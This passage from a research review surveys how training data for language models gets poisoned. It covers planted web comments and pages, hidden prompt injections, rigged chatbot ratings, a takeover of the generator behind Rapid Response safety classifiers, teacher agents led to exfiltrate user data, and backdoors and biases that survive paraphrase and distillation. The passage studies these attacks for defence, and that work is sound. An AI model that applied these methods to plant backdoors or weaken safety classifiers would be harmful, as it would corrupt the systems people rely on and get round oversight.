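| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | Worked at every size up to 13 billion parameters; not tested after tuning | 190,000 |
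| Running a script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts after tuning, in a single run | 1.9 million |
| Preferring one company (Graf and colleagues) | About 10,000 | 11 points before tuning, 2 after | 8 million |
| Running a script after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | About 10% of prompts after tuning | 380 million |

One person with a script could probably run a campaign on the scale of the first row. The last row would involve posting roughly 13 million comments, which someone would surely notice.

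### Pages that the attacker owns

Website owners control whole pages rather than the few lines a commenter can add, and some already serve bad text to AI crawlers on purpose. Crawler traps, also called tarpits, serve crawlers an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time. Data-poisoning services supply text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, all from addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One page from a trap called Nepenthes was also in FineWeb, the dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. One page won't affect a model, but its presence shows that deliberately useless text can reach a published training set.

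The researchers also ran the tools' output through public filtering pipelines. About two-thirds of one poisoning service's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the samples passed the filters built for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Only 16.4% of the text from the traps survived filtering at first, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised that to 91.9%.

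These rates aren't directly comparable with the 5.5% for comments, because the pipelines differ from the one Graf and colleagues used. Still, much of the gap is probably because a page's owner can adjust everything on the page until it passes, while a commenter can't fix the formatting of the article above the comment.

Zhang and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, which found that buying about $60 worth of expired web domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The attack works when a dataset lists links and users download the files themselves, so it wouldn't affect a corpus such as FineWeb, which distributes the text itself.

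### Instructions on live web pages

The text in these experiments was meant to poison a training set. Web pages can also contain instructions aimed at models, which a generator or rating model might follow. To find out how common these are, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. They found more using two search tools for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections.

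Few of these instructions look like attempts to corrupt training data. More than half are meant to disrupt whatever model reads the page, usually by asking for nonsense. If a generator followed a request for random numbers, the result would be a useless training example that a filter could easily catch. Other instructions are meant to stop a model from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or to expose bots. About a tenth promote a product, a source or a person, and these are closer to the water-filter example.

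Site operators wrote roughly 81% of the Common Crawl injections, and only 1.8% came from user comments. So the route that Graf and colleagues measured was open, but hardly anyone used it for recognisable instructions. These counts are a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses new wording and most other languages. It also misses false claims that contain no instruction.

About 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays. More than half of the total were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Others were in metadata, code comments and structured data for search engines. The remaining 30% were in ordinary page elements, but styling such as white text on a white background hid 92% of those that the researchers could still check. In all, at least 87% were invisible to a human visitor.

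Khodayari and colleagues did not study training pipelines, but the injections' locations suggest which ones would reach a model through different pipelines. Headers aren't part of the HTML, so a model given raw HTML would receive at most 49% of these injections. Text extraction should also remove most metadata and code comments, which leaves at most 30%.

Extraction can keep text that people can't see on the page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put six instructions on a fake council page about bin collections. The extractors dropped the one in an HTML comment and the one in an image description. They kept the other four as ordinary text, including three that were hidden by styling. NVIDIA's pipeline for cleaning programming pages probably had a similar weakness, because it used Lynx, a text-only browser that largely ignores styling.

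Extraction may also make a model more likely to follow the injections that survive it. In another part of the survey, 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of the injections. They followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. Small models did worst, at 8% on plain text. The researchers think markup helps a model recognise hidden text, and that without it, an injection looks like part of the article.

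The comparison is not entirely fair. About a fifth of the HTML trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the model could not follow the injection in those trials. On the other hand, the plain-text trials used the same 100 injections, and stripping the HTML had probably removed some of them. In a training pipeline, extraction probably lets fewer injections through but makes the remaining ones more dangerous. However, a generator's prompt differs from a request for a summary, so the percentages may not apply to generators.

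### Conversations and ratings

Chatbot users type their text straight into the developer's system, so no crawler has to collect it. Many chatbots also let users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and developers can use those ratings to train the model to give more answers like the ones people liked.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a user who can only rate a model's replies can still get chosen text into its feedback data. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true reply and a false one, then gives a thumbs up when the false reply appears. GPT-5 produced the false reply in 43% of trials, so an attacker would usually need only a few attempts. Including the question that the attacker wants the model to get wrong helps the model learn to associate the false reply with that question.

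The researchers simulated the resulting logs with 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them from the attacker, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The false claims included one about an animal that doesn't exist. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim on 65% of questions, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. With 100 poisoned ratings mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate for fake news was still 73%. As with pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion.

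Multiple-choice tests make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked open questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. When half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but a real service is unlikely to get half its ratings from one attacker.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker used only 200 poisoned ratings to reward programs that skipped a security check when connecting to a financial website, and the trained model then skipped the check in 60% of open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is easier because the model can already write both versions, so training only has to change which one it favors, whereas the animal example requires it to learn something that contradicts its earlier training.

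The main results come from one small model, and a second training method produced much smaller effects, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Commercial services may also have protections that the researchers couldn't test. A developer who looked would easily find hundreds of ratings on requests to choose at random between the same two replies. Outsiders can't produce a HalfLife estimate for this route because companies keep their conversation logs private.

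Outside text can enter more directly through public fine-tuning datasets, since anyone can upload one and a developer may train on it without checking every example. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models mention a chosen country, year, animal or name when writing a poem or story. In the configuration that worked best for each model, 11 of 12 models mentioned the chosen item more than 70% of the time. The average across all configurations in the main poetry test was 39%.

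More complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to give a 4-billion-parameter model a backdoor that makes it use a tool without the user's knowledge. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. Adding clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor, and it made the backdoor harder to find because they taught the model to behave normally whenever the trigger was absent.

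## Instructions that take over a data generator

A takeover is the extreme case of obeying planted text, in which a generator stops doing the developer's task and follows instructions in its source text instead. In the water-filter example, a generator that slants one of its five exam questions has only partly obeyed the planted sentence. In a takeover, it would drop the exam and write whatever the sentence told it to.

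In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker's own text is the training example, as with the comments that Graf and colleagues studied. In a takeover, the attacker's text is only the seed from which the generator writes training examples, so the document that the developer's filters check on the way in is not the one the model trains on. A text that no developer would accept as a training example can therefore still be used to generate them.

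The two can overlap, because planted text can include finished examples for the generator to copy. The attacker's words then end up in the training set as the generator's output, with whatever label the developer gives such output.

The main experiment on takeover is by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Rapid Response, a method for updating safety classifiers.

### How Rapid Response works

The classifiers in question read what users send to a chatbot and block harmful requests. People keep finding jailbreaks that get past them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers should rely less on building a classifier that withstands every attack and more on repairing it quickly after each new one. The method has three steps:

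1. The developer collects jailbreaks that got past the classifier. A slower check on the chatbot's answers, by people or another model, finds them after the fact.
2. A generator reads the collected jailbreaks and writes variants in the same style that ask for other harmful things.
3. The developer retrains the classifier on the variants, labelled unsafe, together with ordinary chats labelled safe.

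Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak techniques and had Llama 3.1 70B write 1,000 variants for each. With one collected example per technique, the best version of their defense cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and of modified attacks by 93.6%. When they retrained a classifier on the collected examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added the variants. Developers therefore have a good reason to use a generator to produce variants of the attacks they collect. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it, and left that question to later research.

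Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of Rapid Response on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variants of the earlier half reduced the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's production safeguards. Anthropic wrote only that it "can use" the method, so its report confirms that the method was tested and is available, but not that it is in production.

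In 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether it ever feeds the submissions to a generator. OpenAI has described a similar "rapid response loop" for its Atlas browser, but the attacks behind the update it announced came from its own automated red-teaming, so outsiders would have no obvious way to add text to them.

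### What the attacker could change

Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit jailbreaks and edit their wording, but can't change the harmless chats or the labels. Each edited jailbreak must remain a real attack, or the developer would have no reason to collect it.

The researchers met that requirement with an instruction that applied only if the model reading the text had been asked to write variants. In any other setting, the model was supposed to ignore the instruction and treat the text as an ordinary jailbreak. A developer who tested a submission would therefore confirm that it was a real attack.

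To check this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each jailbreak was harmful and whether it pursued the same goal as the original request. It rated 97% of the altered jailbreaks as harmful, compared with 90% of the unaltered ones, and judged that about 88% and 89%, respectively, pursued the same goal. Screening submissions this way would have removed no more of the altered jailbreaks than of the unaltered ones.

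Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models wrote the variants. GPT and Claude models refused the task, while Gemini's safety filters are adjustable. The classifier was Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers started with 300 jailbreaks for each of three techniques, and the generator wrote 1,000 variants per technique. They added 3,000 harmless chats from WildChat, for a training set of 6,000 examples. In the main runs, the attacker altered only jailbreaks made with PAIR, a technique in which one model keeps revising a request until another complies.

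The researchers did all this in a reconstruction of the method and did not attack any company's system. Before publishing, they shared the findings with the developers they thought might be affected.

### Eighteen jailbreaks

The generator turned 300 jailbreaks of each technique into 1,000 variants, so each jailbreak yielded an average of about 3.33 training examples. An attacker could therefore supply 1% of the training set, or 60 of its 6,000 examples, by altering 60 / 3.33 ≈ 18 jailbreaks.

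The generator used each jailbreak three or four times, so 18 jailbreaks produce 54 to 72 examples if every injection works. Some injections failed, so the paper's poisoning rates are slightly too high.

| | Before generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from altered jailbreaks | 18 | 60 |
| Examples from other jailbreaks | 882 | 2,940 |
| Harmless chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Attacker's share of the total | 0.46% | 1% |

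The attacker's share of the unsafe examples stays at 2% because the generator multiplies all jailbreaks equally. The attacker's share of the whole set roughly doubles because the generator doesn't multiply the harmless chats. The number of poisoned examples more than triples, and in several of the earlier experiments that number mattered more than the share.

Huang and colleagues write that one input can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples. The figure in their own experiment was only 3.3, but hundreds would be possible in the original version of Rapid Response. When Peng and colleagues had only one example of a technique, they generated all 1,000 variants from it. If an attacker had altered that example, it could have been the source of around a sixth of the unsafe training data. Neither team tested this. The amplification is greatest when the developer has seen a new technique only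 once or twice, which is the situation Rapid Response was designed for.

### False alarms

In the first set of attacks, the planted instruction made the generator write harmless questions of a type the attacker had chosen. The pipeline labelled everything the generator wrote as unsafe, so the classifier learned to block questions of that type.

One version targeted the format of a question. Huang and colleagues presented questions from the MMLU exam as plain text, as multiple choice, and in three data and web-page formats (JSON, HTML and YAML). At a poisoning rate of 1%, the classifier flagged 90.5% of harmless questions when the target was plain text and 100% when it was any of the other four formats. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none.

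The false alarms were mostly limited to the chosen format. The main exception was when that format was multiple choice, because the poison then also caused false alarms on 22% of plain-text questions and 23% of YAML questions. The results were similar on GPQA, a harder science exam from which the attacker had taken no examples, so the classifier had apparently learned to flag the format regardless of the question's topic.

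Another version of the attack targeted individual subjects. Across five of them, the classifier flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions in the targeted subject and 4.7% in the others. The effect was strongest for professional law, at 98%, and weakest for high-school biology, at 47%. Poisoning aimed at econometrics also affected other quantitative subjects.

The researchers also targeted names. When they chose "ChatGPT", the classifier blocked 95% of harmless queries that mentioned it, but fewer than 12% of those about Claude or Gemini. When they targeted Claude or Gemini instead, training the classifier in smaller batches raised the success rate to 97% or more, but the classifier then also blocked between 30% and 56% of harmless queries about the other assistants.

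Making the classifier flag ordinary queries in general was harder. Poisoning 5% of the training set raised the share of harmless queries it flagged from between 0.8% and 3.2% to between 39% and 50% across four datasets. The harmless training chats came from the same source as the attacker's examples, so including such chats did not protect the classifier.

A developer would notice a classifier that blocks two in five ordinary queries, and would not release it. Huang and colleagues point out that the developer might respond by making the classifier less strict, which would let more real jailbreaks through. The narrow attacks are more likely to reach users. In the runs that targeted names, the false-alarm rate on ordinary chats stayed below 1%, so a general test would have missed the problem. A developer would have to test the classifier on specific subjects, such as law questions or queries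 about a particular company.

Some increase in false alarms is also normal. In Anthropic's test, the share of biology exam questions that the classifier flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5% with no attacker involved, probably because the variants made it stricter about biology in general. A developer might attribute a small increase caused by poisoning to the same effect. A developer who measured an increase to 98% would find it hard to explain that way.

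Huang and colleagues also used the takeover to weaken detection. In the most successful case, the classifier missed 96% of harmful requests under conditions that the attacker controlled.

### Why the task helps the attacker

Most indirect injections appear in text that isn't supposed to contain instructions, such as a page about water filters, where a sentence addressed to an AI system looks out of place. An injection is harder to spot in a jailbreak, which is already addressed to an AI system and usually demands something improper. The developer also can't remove all the instructions without removing the jailbreaks. A detector that Huang and colleagues tried missed about a tenth of the altered jailbreaks.

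The generator also has to pay close attention to the instructions in the text. It can't write a good variant of a jailbreak without working out how the jailbreak operates. Peng and colleagues had their generator summarise each jailbreak's strategy before imitating it. A model that is only cleaning a web page can often do so without considering any instructions on the page.

Developers need a generator that will do this work. Peng and colleagues wrote the first words of the model's reply themselves to make it comply, and Huang and colleagues had to rule out two model families that refused. This selection may favour models that are also more likely to follow planted instructions, though neither paper tested that. The two traits don't always occur together, since an injection-resistant generator in the same study wrote variants and ignored the planted instruction.

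The attacker can also predict the task, because any prompt for this job has to include a request for variants in some form. The planted instruction can use that request as its trigger. Rewording the prompt might defeat a crude trigger, but the developer can't remove the request itself.

The output is hard to check because it is supposed to differ from the source. A reviewer can check a summary or translation against the original, but a jailbreak variant keeps the style and changes the subject, and developers want the variants to be diverse.

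Even so, a person who read the training set would probably find it odd that a harmless question about contract law was labelled "unsafe". Rapid Response gives that label to every output generated from a jailbreak, without checking whether the output is itself a jailbreak. A pipeline that labelled each output by its content would not have this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the variants for harmfulness, but warn that a strict filter could remove some of the diversity that makes them useful.

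### Runs without a takeover

A simpler explanation for the false alarms might be that a jailbreak mentioning ChatGPT is enough to make the classifier flag the name, even if the generator works properly. Huang and colleagues tested this for the attacks on names. Without including any instruction to the generator, they rewrote jailbreaks to include the name, or attached the name or some harmless queries to them.

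Without an injection, the generator could only copy the name into its variants. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the classifier then flagged 9.5% of harmless queries about ChatGPT, 6% of those about Claude and 8.5% of those about Gemini. With the injection, the generator followed the attacker's instructions, and the classifier flagged between 95% and 98% of these queries, about ten times as many.

This is probably because a carried name appears in a request that is still harmful, so the classifier can learn to label the example unsafe from the request itself, without relying much on the name. After a takeover, the example is harmless but labelled unsafe, and the name is the most obvious difference between it and the safe chats.

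No such comparison exists for formats or subjects. Carrying might work better for those, because a jailbreak written as a multiple-choice question would probably have variants in the same form.

In a second control, the researchers skipped the generator and put poisoned examples straight into the training set, again at 1%. They did this only for the attack that weakened detection. The classifier missed 62% to 63% of plain harmful requests, compared with 96% when the poison came through the generator. Direct placement did more damage than the generator on jailbreaks, where the classifier missed 94% to 100%. Direct placement also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier with 86 million parameters.

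It's unclear why direct placement wasn't always more effective than injection, since it has no injection step that can fail. These runs do show that the classifier's weakness doesn't depend on the generator, so any route that delivered the same examples would have done serious harm. The takeover matters because it lets someone who can't edit the training set deliver those examples.

### Generators that read ordinary web pages

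The most common generators, which rewrite web pages, are harder to attack than the one in Rapid Response. A developer who uses Rapid Response looks for attacks, while a comment on a random web page rarely reaches the corpus. Sixty poisoned examples are 1% of a set of 6,000 but a negligible share of a dataset with hundreds of billions of tokens. Pretraining text also has no "unsafe" label for the attacker to exploit, so if a takeover replaced a page about water filters with harmless law questions, the trained model would only learn slightly more about law.

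Developers can also limit the damage by splitting pages into short passages. Graf and colleagues followed a published recipe and gave their rewriting model one paragraph of at most 225 words at a time, so an instruction in a comment could take over only the paragraph that contained it. The most effective injections in Rapid Poison also included 5 to 10 example questions, which would take up much of that space. Injections that only described the desired format had weaker results, which varied by subject, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. A generator that receives whole pages would give an attacker more room.

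Amplification can still work in the attacker's favour, since some pipelines rewrite each page several times. Whether it makes a takeover worthwhile depends on how often the generator obeys:

poisoned outputs per page = number of rewrites × chance that the generator obeys

If a page with injected instructions yields fewer than one poisoned output on average, the attacker would get more poisoned documents by planting finished text, assuming that the developer also trains on the original pages. With five rewrites per page, as in one of NVIDIA's datasets, the generator would have to obey the instructions more than 20% of the time for injection to yield more. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of 3.9% for summaries of plain text. At that rate, a page would yield about 0.2 poisoned outputs, and an attacker who wanted 250 would need to get almost 1,300 pages into the generator's input.

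More sophisticated injections would do better. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested worked more than half the time, which would give about three outputs per page. Neither rate was measured on a rewriting task, so the real rate could be higher or lower than both. If the developer trains only on rewrites, a takeover might also be the only way to deliver text that rewriting would otherwise remove.

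No one appears to have published an example of instructions taking over a generator that rewrites ordinary web pages. The text that Graf and colleagues put through a rewriting model contained no instructions for that model, because it was meant to affect the model later trained on the rewritten text.

The nearest published attack used web pages to take over a different kind of generator. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied a common way of training web agents, in which a strong teacher model explores websites and a smaller student learns from the recordings. They planted an instruction in some of the pages, hidden from human visitors, for the teacher to send the user's information to an outside server.

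The poisoned recordings had to pass two checks. One model inferred a possible goal from what the teacher had done, and another discarded recordings that didn't fit their goal. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples got through, out of about 54,000. After training, the student, Llama 3.1 8B, sent out the information in 92% of test tasks when it encountered the same hidden text, compared with 41% before.

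In a second test, the instruction was in the output of a tool that a customer-service agent used. Only 200 of the 4,000 training examples contained the attack, but its success rate against the student rose from 17% to 100%. The students also improved at their normal work. The customer-service agent's task completion rate rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer who looked only at performance would have thought the data was good.

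This attack made the students more likely to obey one particular text, and the attacker has to show them that text again to benefit. Boisvert and colleagues ran it on benchmark websites, where they could ensure that the teacher encountered the injection often enough. On the open web, an attacker would have to guess which sites a teacher will visit or control a great many of them.

Dataset size is probably a better guide to the risk than whether the source text comes from the web. Fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples, and 10 poisoned ones could be enough for most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested. At 3.3 outputs per seed, an attacker could supply those 10 with three successful takeovers. Bug reports look especially suitable as seeds for this attack because strangers write them, developers build fairly small datasets from them, and a normal bug report already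 contains a request to the reader.

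## What survives rewriting and distillation

Developers might hope that passing text through a model cleans it. A paraphrase changes the wording of its source, and a student model never reads the documents its teacher learned from. How much this helps depends on what the attacker needs to get through:

- An exact string, such as the trigger of a backdoor.
- A format, such as a question followed by an answer.
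- A claim, which can survive in different words.
- A statistical trace, meaning a pattern in wording or probabilities that reflects the model that wrote the text.

### Paraphrased web pages

Graf and colleagues took documents that had passed every filter, inserted one of four kinds of poison in each, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Each test used 257 to 310 documents.

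Strings rarely survived rewriting. When the poison was a trigger followed by random characters, only 1.2% of the rewritten documents still contained it. When it was a passage repeated word for word, the repetition remained in 1.0%. When it was a trigger attached to a harmful request and its answer, the trigger remained in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful answer remained in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than a rival remained in 65.3%.

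About half of the surviving claims also kept their question-and-answer format. Losing that format may weaken a surviving claim, because the little bias that remained in the researchers' largest model after instruction tuning depended on question-and-answer labels.

Multiplying these rates by the 0.13% chance that a comment reaches the corpus gives the chance that the poison reaches a rewritten corpus. The last column uses 250 documents as a yardstick for every kind of poison, although changing a model's opinion of a company probably takes far more.

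| Poison | Survives rewriting | Reaches the rewritten corpus | Pages to try for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without rewriting | – | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Claim about a company | 65.3% | 0.085% | 290,000 |
| Trigger string | 6.7% | 0.0087% | 2.9 million |
| Random characters | 1.2% | 0.0016% | 16 million |
| Verbatim repetition | 1.0% | 0.0013% | 19 million |

Rewriting therefore multiplies the effort needed to plant a claim by about 1.5, a trigger by 15, and random characters by more than 80. These factors apply only if the developer trains on the rewrites alone. Many developers also train on the original pages, which still contain the strings.

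Rewriting can even help an attacker plant a claim. If a pipeline makes five versions of each page, and each prompt preserves as much as this one did, one planted claim becomes about 3.3 copies on average, compared with 0.06 for a string of random characters.

Once a harmful exchange loses its trigger, the surviving answer can no longer teach the model to misbehave on a secret signal. It may still teach the model to misbehave in general, which is easier to notice in testing. A backdoor that doesn't depend on a strange string would probably survive rewriting better. A faithful paraphrase might well keep the plain-prose rules and company-name trigger that Hu and colleagues used, though nobody seems to have tested this.

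### Rewriting on purpose

Some researchers use rewriting as a defence. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite poisoned fine-tuning data before they trained four small models on it. Averaged over five kinds of attack, the backdoors worked 74.6% of the time without a defence, 41.0% with plain paraphrasing, and 30.7% with the best version, in which the rewriting model also saw harmless examples similar to the text it was rewriting.

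These results are poor for a method that removed 93% of the triggers in Graf and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that some well-known backdoors use ordinary phrases as triggers, such as a statement of the current year, which a paraphrase would tend to keep. Fine-tuning also needs few poisoned examples to implant a backdoor, so a small surviving fraction may be enough.

Halloran and Bhatt also tested poisoned data with no trigger, which weakens a model's refusals in general. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced the effect of these attacks by only 23% on average, compared with about 45% for the backdoors. This gap fits the results on web pages, where content survived better than strings. With the harmless examples, the reduction for the triggerless attacks was 55%.

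### Poison that stays in the teacher

A model that has learned from poisoned data may later generate synthetic training data. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and the student is often smaller and costs less to run.

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* tested whether poison spreads through synthetic data. The researchers poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, then collected the model's answers to ordinary queries as synthetic data. One attack taught the model that *e*, the base of natural logarithms, is 3.14. The model gave the false value every time the researchers asked for it in testing, but only 0.22% of its synthetic answers contained it. The paper puts the usual rate for ordinary attacks below 0.1%, although its detailed results range from zero to 1.1%.

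The rates are low because few queries are about the poisoned topics. In large public query sets, between zero and 0.24% were. Poisoning more of the teacher's data wouldn't change this, since the attacker doesn't choose what the developer asks the teacher.

The attack that does spread places the claim inside answers to unrelated questions, such as a request for a travel itinerary. The teacher then learns to insert the claim into its answers generally, even when the queries are ordinary. In the version that spread the most, the false value of *e* appeared in 62% of the synthetic answers, and the teacher still gave it in 95% of direct tests. For a claim that OpenAI is the best technology company, the figures were 88% and 68%. The same approach, applied to backdoors, raised the share of synthetic answers containing the poison from under 0.5% to between 22% and 67%.

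The paper reports that attack success in the students was comparable to that in their teachers, and it presents the students' results as graphs. The researchers also trained five models in succession, each on the output of the one before. Ordinary poison faded sharply after the first model, but embedded poison persisted.

These infection rates count any answer that contains the claim, even one that rejects it. In one published example, the model wrote that *e* is 3.14 and then pointed out that this is the value of π. A developer would also easily notice remarks about *e* in most answers on unrelated subjects. A stealthier version, which surrounded the claim with linking sentences, had lower infection rates of 14% to 58%.

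### Bias that grows in the student

Poisoned behavior spreads from teacher to student much more easily when the developer's queries elicit it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned a Gemma 2 9B teacher so that its answers advertised a fictional company called Gibble, then distilled it into a Gemma 2 2B student. They assumed that the attacker could sample queries from the tasks the developer would later use for distillation.

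In one version, the attacker wanted adverts only in summaries of product reviews, and 25 poisoned examples out of 10,000 were enough. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither advertised it on other tasks. The 7.5-point difference may be noise, because the results varied by 7 to 10 points over three runs.

The increase from teacher to student is clearer in a second version, where the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had seen in training, the teacher inserted adverts 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%.

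The student's training set probably explains the increase. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained an advert, and the attacker supplied those 50 examples. But the teacher then inserted adverts into about 69% of its answers on the tasks used for distillation. At that rate, around 3,500 of the student's 5,000 examples would have promoted Gibble.

This is the same kind of amplification as in a generator takeover, but it doesn't require any planted text in the generator's input. Because it relies on a bias that appears in ordinary answers, anyone who read a sample of the student's training data could see the adverts.

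### Backdoors in text and in probabilities

A backdoor is harder to pass on because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger. The student may still learn it, depending partly on the method of distillation. Some developers train the student only on the teacher's text, while others also use the teacher's logits, the raw scores used to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Logits show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce, but getting them usually requires direct access to the model.

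*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distilled six Llama 2 models with previously published backdoors, using logits and clean prompts. The backdoors made the teachers comply with between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but the students complied with less than 6%. The triggers were so rare in the prompts that the students could learn almost nothing about the backdoors from the teachers' outputs.

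The researchers then built triggers from several common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce the forbidden behaviour, usually without changing what it writes. The student learns these small shifts, which add up when all the words appear together. This raised the success rate in students to as much as 60%. In this case the attacker supplies the teacher, for instance by uploading it to a model-sharing website.

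*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, October 2026) directly compared distillation from text with distillation from logits. The backdoored teachers refused any request that contained a trigger, but none of the students saw the complete backdoor in action. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than models that had no backdoored teacher. Students trained on logits refused 20.5% on average, and one refused 85.5% when the trigger consisted of common words.

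### The teacher or the triggered prompts

In practice, a developer who collects prompts from the public could pick up some that contain the trigger. A backdoored teacher would then write the attacker's response into the training data, and the student might learn the backdoor from those few examples alone.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Inherited or Learned?* (November 2026). They gave teacher models from three families a backdoor that produces a fixed refusal when a prompt contains a rare two-letter string. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student model on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

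A student that refuses after any odd string has not learned the same backdoor as one that refuses only after the right string. The researchers therefore measured selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings

A score near 1 means the model responds to the trigger and little else, while a score near 0 means the trigger has no special effect.

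| Model family | Position of the trigger | Student with a teacher | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | End of the prompt | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | End of the prompt | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | End of the prompt | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.03 | −0.01 |

When the trigger was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students needed only the 150 poisoned examples. The teacher mattered for Qwen, the smallest student, and for triggers in random positions, which are harder to learn.

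Much of the Qwen teacher's help came from its clean answers. Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text, without logits, had a selectivity of 0.40. Students without a teacher had the same 150 poisoned examples but a selectivity of only 0.01, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a related model is easier for a student to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples. If so, the teacher's clean text helped the student learn the backdoor without containing any sign of it.

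The data also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also responded to it in the middle in 44% to 89% of cases. Their students did so in only 10% to 14%. A developer who tested such a student only with the trigger in the middle could easily conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor.

With no triggered prompts in the data, selectivity was almost exactly zero in every family. This is weaker evidence than it looks that rare triggers don't spread without examples, because the test counted only refusals in the exact wording the teacher had learned. Mansurov and colleagues found that their students nearly always refused in different words. A test for the exact sentence gave 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests. They also found some transfer of rare triggers through logits, up to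 46% in one student, so whether rare triggers spread without examples remains open for that method. For students trained on text alone, their results agree with Sumit and colleagues'.

An outsider who can only write prompts can therefore plant a backdoor only if the teacher is poisoned, because a clean teacher would answer a triggered prompt normally and the student would have no backdoor to learn. If the outsider can also supply the answers, the teacher doesn't need to be poisoned, at least for a simple trigger in a fixed position.

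### Traits in unrelated text

In the experiments on adverts and embedded claims, a reader could find the poison in the training data. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data appears unrelated to what the student model learns. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations.

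*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that a student only sometimes picks up the trait, although the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The paper links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026) showed that paraphrases can carry traits too. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

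This student chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often, and eagles 11 points more often, than a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it wasn't statistically significant for owls.

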